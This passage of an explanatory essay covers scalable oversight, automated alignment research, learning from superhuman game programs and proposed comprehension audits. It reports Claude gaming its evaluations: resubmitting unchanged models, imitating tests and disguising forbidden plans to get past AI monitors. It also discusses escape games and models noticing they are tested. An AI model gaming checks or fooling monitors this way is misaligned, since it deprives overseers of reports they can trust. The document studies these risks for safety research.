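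Engels and colleagues estimated the ratings by having language models play four games against each other. Using the best number of stages for each game, they calculated how often oversight would succeed if the final system were 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability:

| Game | Calculated success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate before a judge | 51.7% |
| Finding a player with a secret role | 13.5% |
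| Finding a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Preventing an AI's escape in a role-playing game | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would be right 50 per cent of the time in debate, so its much higher figure is less impressive than it looks beside the others. The success rates generally fall as the final system becomes more capable.

Encouragingly, more capable models were better overseers in the debate and escape games but hardly better at evading oversight. In the game with hidden faults, extra ability helped the system being overseen more than it helped the overseer. Even there, more capable models were mainly better at making faults that worked, and those faults were no harder to notice.

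These percentages are not forecasts for real AI systems. Engels and colleagues told the models to act as opponents, and a model role-playing an escape may behave differently from one actually trying to escape. They also tested only single stages and multiplied the results, which assumes that one stage does not affect the next. In a real chain, an overseer might approve a dishonest system, which could then deliberately approve a dishonest successor. One failure would then make the next more likely. But a later overseer might also discover an earlier mistake in time to correct it.

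The planner may also have to repeat the process for each new generation of AI. Engels and colleagues show that even a small risk adds up if every failure is permanent. With a 5 per cent chance of losing control each time, the chance of still having control falls below half after 14 repetitions.

### Letting AI systems do the research

At each stage, someone has to work out how to align the next system. Anthropic's experiment with weak teachers gave part of this work to AI. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) went further and had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten known faults in small language models, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

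Five copies of Claude worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The copies could read one another's results and code. The rules prohibited training the small model on a stronger model's answers and disqualified any method that significantly lowered its scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

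Claude found methods that helped with all ten faults. They closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, according to Anthropic's summary. For every fault, the best method also improved the model's score on a test Claude had not seen. Chen and colleagues then tried selected methods on models up to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements carried over.

They also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, giving them up to eight hours for each idea. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the researchers worked on. The comparison was unfair to the researchers because they could not test and revise their ideas, and because Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck. But Claude did no better when it started from a researcher's idea than when it chose its own direction, so it does not seem to have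 needed the researchers' ideas.

A smaller experiment comes closer to the planner's problem. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying more than 50 sets of training examples on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The best set raised the early version's score on an automated audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

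This is a real example of a weaker AI helping to align a stronger one, but the two models were very close, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general capability. The audit covered only the ten faults that Sonnet was trying to reduce, and Sonnet had used it throughout to choose between its attempts. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

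### Who checks the researchers

People chose the ten faults and the tests. Two AI monitors then reviewed each method before it ran, one checking the code for forbidden shortcuts and the other checking that Claude had described the method honestly. Afterwards, another monitor read the records of Claude's work, including its written reasoning. Chen and colleagues counted 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating.

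In 26 of those cases, Claude resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it wrote training data that imitated the test or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. None of the 39 became a method that Chen and colleagues reported. In the earlier experiment with weak teachers, one copy of Claude noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignored the teacher.

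The 39 cases include only the cheating that the monitors caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most of it, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not. Claude Opus 4.8 did both the research and the monitoring, so it may have missed mistakes that it was prone to make.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that research by AI could mislead people even if no system is trying to deceive them. Before each new stage, someone has to estimate how likely the next system is to be secretly pursuing its own aims. This estimate depends partly on judgements, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. If people train an AI by rewarding research they approve of, it will learn to avoid the mistakes they notice, so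 the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones they miss.

An AI may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that tests whether a model is scheming and gives the test file a name that reveals its purpose. The model could then see that it was being tested and behave well for that reason. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake.

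Even if each study is sound, people may combine the results badly. Suppose ten studies look for hidden aims in a new system, and each has a 30 per cent chance of missing them. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss them is about 6 in a million. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems work, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong and makes every study useless. The chance that all ten miss them is then about 10 per cent. Copies of one AI are especially likely to share such assumptions, and they can produce hundreds of studies that look like separate evidence.

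Scientists usually discover their shared mistakes eventually. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity led the field to abandon the idea. But if people wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe, they may discover the mistake only after releasing the system.

Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that splitting the work into smaller questions will solve this, because experts may disagree about some of those too, such as how relevant a particular experiment is. They still think splitting is useful if the smaller judgements are easier than the original one, but they know of no existing method that satisfactorily combines answers whose errors may be related.

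Chen and colleagues partly avoid these problems by working on faults for which researchers already have tests. The scores then depend on tests people chose beforehand, so nobody has to judge whether Claude's arguments are convincing. This seems a sensible place to begin, but it helps only with faults someone has already thought of. Chen and colleagues suggest training an AI to predict the next generation's faults from those of earlier ones. But it could learn only from faults that people had eventually noticed, so it might be least useful for the kind they always miss.

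### Whether oversight can keep pace

Research on capability may also speed up more than research on alignment. Claude could try hundreds of methods because each took about half an hour to train. But some serious faults may appear only after an AI has worked on something for days, and Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly because researchers have to wait to see them.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a race between oversight and capability. In the model, whether oversight keeps up in the long run depends on the exponents that describe how the two kinds of progress grow. Devoting a larger fixed share of all research effort to oversight does not usually change the outcome.

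A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose capability grows in proportion to the effort put into it, while oversight grows only with the square root of its own effort. If total effort grows a hundredfold and the shares stay the same, capability grows a hundredfold and oversight only tenfold. Raising oversight's share from 10 to 40 per cent would double oversight and reduce capability by a third, tripling the ratio of oversight to capability. But once total effort had grown ninefold, the ratio would be back where it started. Changing the shares would permanently improve the ratio only if both kinds of progress responded to effort in the same way, which matches the exception that Li and colleagues find.

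They stress that their numerical results are not forecasts of AI development. A temporary improvement could be very valuable to a planner, who might need oversight to keep up only until she had dealt with a particular danger. She could also keep raising the share as capability grew, at least for a while.

She might also slow the race by requiring people to check each system before it helps build the next. In another version of their model, Li and colleagues find that any fixed delay before an improvement comes into use prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but growth still accelerates. If each check took the same time, capability would increase more during each one than during the last, so each overseer would face a larger gap than the one before.

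## Raising one's own understanding first

An overseer can also narrow the gap by learning. The eleventh-century household could not judge the drawing of an air conditioner, but a few months of physics lessons would have changed that. No number of lessons could have taught Conitzer's ants relativity. Before relying on education, a planner would want to know whether it could give her the understanding she lacks.

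### Ideas that may be closed to us

In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn defined a kind of mind as *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot let it grasp that property or theory. He thinks human minds are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. He also thinks this explanation is natural and that another kind of mind might find it. People understand things by taking them apart and finding laws for how the parts combine, and he suspects this will never work for consciousness.

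The philosopher Jerry Fodor had argued for closure more generally in 1983. He said that every finite mind has a built-in structure that limits what it can represent, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". In *The end of science?* (2020), Boudry, Vlerick and Edis also discuss an evolutionary argument by Steven Pinker. Our ancestors did not need to understand the whole universe to have children, so natural selection would not have favored a brain that could.

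The physicist David Deutsch rejects all this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He thinks people can understand anything that anyone can explain. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A universal computer can carry out any computation that another computer can, given enough time and memory.
2. Brains obey the laws of physics, and a universal computer can simulate anything that does. Whatever a mind does is therefore a computation.
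3. A person with enough paper can carry out any computation.
4. So other minds can differ from ours only in speed and memory, and we can add to both.

A person can carry out a computation without understanding it. A clerk who worked through Deep Blue's program by hand would find its moves without seeing why they were good. Deutsch can reply that understanding is also a computation, which a person could learn to perform in her own head. But his argument doesn't show that a human brain can reorganise itself to do this, or do so within a lifetime.

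Speed and memory may also matter more than Deutsch allows. Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, notes that people can hold only five to seven items in mind at once, and that human languages have about 30,000 common words. Artificial neural networks can form millions of groupings that look like concepts, most of which have no name. A bigger brain might use many more concepts than ours, but Wolfram doubts that any mind could have enough, because the only way to find out what some systems will do is to run them step by step, however intelligent one is.

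The philosopher Andy Clark thinks brain size is the wrong thing to look at because people, unlike cats, keep making tools that change what they can think, from writing to calculators and chatbots. With each new set of tools, people become a different thinking system, which can then make better tools. Clark considers the worry that people might gain more and more control over the world this way without a satisfying sense of why their methods work.

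Boudry and colleagues think that McGinn and others confuse being unable to represent some part of the world accurately with being unable to grasp an accurate theory intuitively. Mathematicians can prove that a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, has 16 corners and 32 edges, though probably none of them can picture it. Physicists likewise predict the results of quantum experiments very accurately and still find the theory bewildering. So people's bewilderment about consciousness is weak evidence that they will never have a correct theory of it.

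A planner with an accurate theory could check a delegate's calculations without an intuitive grasp of the theory, but lacking that intuition would limit her in other ways. Boudry and colleagues observe that an expert in quantum mechanics can often feel that a conclusion is wrong before finding the mistake, while a beginner can only trust the mathematics. A planner in the beginner's position might verify every line of a plan without noticing that it left out something important.

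### What would settle the question

Boudry and colleagues argue that anyone who calls a problem permanently beyond human understanding has to show that no possible combination of tools would bring us closer to solving it. They imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago and concluding that creatures with such brains could never understand curved space-time. The aliens would have been wrong, although human brains have hardly changed since.

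This is a good warning against confident claims of closure, but nobody could meet the standard it sets, because nobody can list the tools that people have yet to invent. The history of science is also a biased sample. It includes only the ideas that people eventually had, so it would look much the same even if there were many others they could never have.

Better evidence for closure would be an idea that a machine uses successfully but that able people cannot learn to apply, even with good teachers, good tools and plenty of time. The evidence would be stronger if someone could say what the learners lacked. Evidence against closure would be people learning an idea from a superior mind and using it on problems they had not seen, though one such case would show only that this idea was within reach. Boudry and colleagues suspect that there is no sharp limit and that progress would instead get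 slower and more expensive.

### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so it may use ideas that no person has had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract some of these ideas and teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

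AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers, *z*. The program also compares possible continuations and prefers some to others. Schut and colleagues took a line of play that it preferred (+) and one that it rejected (−), and looked for a list of weights *v* that solves

$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every step } t.$$

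The weights define a pattern that is at least as strong in the preferred line as in the rejected one at every step. Minimising their total size leaves most of them at zero, which excludes irrelevant features. Schut and colleagues treated each solution as a possible concept.

They then tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the finished program's moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They dropped 27.1 per cent of the rest because patterns from AlphaZero's games did not describe them consistently better than patterns from human games did.

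In one of the resulting puzzles, a grandmaster put his bishop on the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black to push a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The purpose of the detour becomes clear only several moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White stands better after this exchange because the pawn's move to h6 has exposed Black's king, and would be losing if the pawn had not moved.

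Each grandmaster solved one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts, without ever being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, their score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because 13 whole-number changes with this average and this split of gains and losses must have a standard error of at least 0.3. Even then, the gain would be unlikely to be due to chance alone.

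It is harder to say what the grandmasters learned, because no comparison group studied ordinary puzzles and the puzzles after the lesson may have been easier. Schut and colleagues also mention that the lessons may only have prompted the players to look for strange moves. They call the study a proof of concept.

The study also can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers selected concepts that were easy to teach to another program. The grandmasters already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination surprised them. A planner who lacks the basic concepts, as the household did, has more to learn.

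### Professional Go after AlphaGo

A much larger body of evidence comes from Go, where professionals began studying with superhuman programs soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the program KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move KataGo would have played. If KataGo's move gave a 50 per cent chance and the player's gave 47, the player's move scored 97.

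The quality of play changed comparatively little for 66 years and then rose sharply. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that made its sequence differ from every earlier game in their collection. After the programs appeared, players made this new move sooner, and it scored about 1.11 points higher than in the earlier period, while other moves gained about 0.60. After allowing for the player and the stage of the game, the gap between the new move and the others, which had scored higher, shrank from 0.61 points to 0.09.

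Players might only have memorised the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memory would not help. They removed the 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though by move 21 almost every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred move improved as well.

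These checks make pure memorisation unlikely, but copying may still explain part of the change. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched such a program's choices much more often since one became publicly available in 2017. A player could also copy a general habit, such as an early move in the corner, without copying any exact sequence or knowing why it works. KataGo would probably rate the habit highly, since players train with programs like it.

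Shin and colleagues do not claim to have shown that novelty caused the better play. There is stronger evidence that the programs caused it. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of such research, describes a study of Korean players who lost access to the software during army service. They did not improve significantly, while peers with access did. The review also reports that younger players gained considerably more than older ones, and that in one study the improvement levelled off within two years at about two percentage points.

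Go players have learned from a superior mind without catching up with it. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. After losing to an earlier version in 2017, the world's top player, Ke Jie, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that AlphaGo Zero beat that version 89–11 a few months later. A planner who waited until she completely understood her delegate might see its successor arrive first. But she may only need to understand enough to ask better questions and catch more mistakes, and a gain the size of the one seen in Go could be worthwhile for that purpose.

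### Looking for something new instead of the goal

Go players knew what they wanted to improve at, but a planner who hopes for an understanding she cannot yet conceive has to decide what to study without knowing what will matter. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who work on programs that imitate evolution, argue that aiming directly at an ambitious result is often a poor way to reach it, because the steps that lead to it do not resemble it.

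Stanley's favourite example comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors choose pictures they like and a program breeds variations on them. One series of choices produced a picture of a skull. Stanley reports in workshop slides that when a program tried to breed the skull by favouring whatever looked most like it, the results were still terrible after 30,000 generations. The skull's ancestors did not look like skulls, and people had kept them because they were interesting for other reasons.

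Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested the idea with simulated robots in a maze. Each robot senses only what is near it, and evolution changes the program that steers it. The usual method breeds each generation from the robots that finished closest to the goal. Because the maze has dead ends close to the goal, this method keeps producing robots that drive into them. A robot that sets off along the correct route may have to move away from the goal first, and the method discards it.

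*Novelty search* ignores the goal and rewards robots for finishing somewhere new. If *x* is the place where a robot stops and μ₁ to μ<sub>k</sub> are the nearest places where other robots have stopped, its score is

$$\rho(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

Once many robots have ended up in a dead end, another robot that stops there scores almost nothing, so the search moves on. In the harder maze, searching for the goal almost always failed, while novelty search succeeded in nearly every attempt. Novelty search also did better at evolving a two-legged robot that could walk. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) later reported tests in several mazes. Searching for the goal was fairly efficient in a maze of medium difficulty, but it found no solution in 100 runs of the most deceptive maze.

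The experiments support a narrower claim than the slogan "abandon objectives". The maze's walls limited where robots could stop, so robots that kept stopping in new places would eventually reach the goal. Lehman and Stanley also chose what counted as new. If they had rewarded robots for turning their wheels in new ways, many could have earned the reward without going anywhere. Someone also still had to recognise when a robot had reached the goal.

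Novelty is a much weaker guide when there are more ways to be new. If two measurements describe what a robot does and each can take 100 values, there are 10,000 possible behaviours. With ten measurements there are 10²⁰, and a search could keep producing new behaviours without ever finding a useful one. *Evolutionary Algorithms using Combined Objective and Novelty*, a student project, found that in mazes without outer walls, rewarding both novelty and progress worked better than rewarding either alone. When people already know the main steps, as engineers largely did before the Moon landings, aiming at the goal also works well.

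A robot that reaches a dead end wastes only some computing time, but someone who explored new viruses or new kinds of AI the same way might not get a second attempt. The claim is therefore most useful as advice about learning, where a wrong turn usually does little harm. Greek geometers studied the ellipse about 1,800 years before Johannes Kepler found that planets move in one, and they could not have justified the work as research on planetary orbits.

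### The long reflection

A civilisation can follow that advice only if it has time. This is part of the case for the *long reflection*, which the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord describes three stages. Humanity first lowers the risk of destroying itself and keeps it low. It then spends as long as it needs, perhaps centuries, working out what kind of future would be best. It waits until then to take irreversible steps, such as settling other galaxies or changing human nature.

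The proposal resembles Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, but people would do the thinking themselves instead of having a machine model it. They could notice when an argument had failed to convince them, and no one would have to decide in advance what "wiser" means. The proposal would also keep options open while people learn.

Waiting is risky, though. Suppose humanity has a 50 per cent chance of choosing well today and would have a 60 per cent chance after a century of thought. Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. If that risk lasted throughout the wait, the chance of surviving and choosing well would be 0.6 × 5/6, or 50 per cent, which is no better than choosing today. This assumes that choosing today would remove the risk. If it would not, waiting looks better. Ord's order of stages makes sense for this reason, but the first stage may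 require irreversible choices, such as who controls advanced AI.

Competition makes the pause hard to keep. A country or company that goes ahead while the others reflect may gain an advantage that lets it decide for everyone, so each has a reason to go first. Preventing this would take a strong agreement or a very powerful authority. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill acknowledges the paradox that people may have to lock in some institutions to stop anyone from locking in their values. Robin Hanson has objected that a government strong enough to hold back change for centuries would probably not give up that power when the time came.

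Somebody would also have to decide who takes part, which arguments are considered and when the reflection is over. A majority might agree because it had learned something, or because one side controlled the schools. The people involved, like Callard's music student, could not easily tell which had happened. MacAskill thinks a full long reflection is unlikely, and suggests aiming for a world with many different societies and free debate, in which better ideas tend to win over time. This avoids putting one authority in charge of the result, but makes the competition harder to control.

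### Testing whether people still understand

AI companies already face a smaller version of this problem. In their October 2026 proposal, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield argue that the volume of AI's work will overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything experts can't understand. The 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released that month are an example of this volume. Anthropic has reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development. A person supervises such work and approves the results but, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, can do so without understanding them.

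They compared code changes in public AI projects from early 2024 and from the second quarter of 2026. The typical regular contributor submitted 183 per cent more code in the later period. Reviewers' comments per line fell to 36 per cent of the earlier level for changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46 per cent for the others. Very roughly, reviewers were writing as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code. This suggests that they gave each line less attention, but a comment count is a poor measure of understanding, and companies may work differently on their private code.

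A *comprehension audit* would test understanding directly:

1. Independent auditors with access to the company's work pick a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained.
2. They study it, then call in the people responsible at short notice.
3. Those people explain in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes what they did, why, and how it could fail. They may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer.
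4. For each important aspect, at least one person has to show that he understood it when the team approved the work.
5. If the team fails, the company may not release anything that depends on the work until the team has put the problem right. Repeated failures suspend the whole unit's permission to release.

Auditors would need to examine only a sample. If a fraction *f* of a company's projects would fail an audit, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If a quarter would fail, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 5 per cent would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. The method is therefore better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at finding a single project that nobody understands, which could be the dangerous one.

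Nobody has tried these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 of the company's. They admit that finding no failures could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audits were useless. Auditors who depend on a company for access may be reluctant to fail it, and a company racing its competitors may weaken the rules.

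The audits might also change how people learn. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in which programmers who used AI with an unfamiliar software library understood it less well afterward. But Go professionals improved with AI, perhaps because they still had to play their matches alone. A researcher who might have to explain her work without help next week would have a similar reason to study what the AI had done.

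But the proposal does not require anyone to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, beyond what the field already knows. Bodkin and colleagues exclude this because otherwise every team would fail. A team could therefore pass by explaining its code, data and test results, even if it could not say what aims the new system had acquired.
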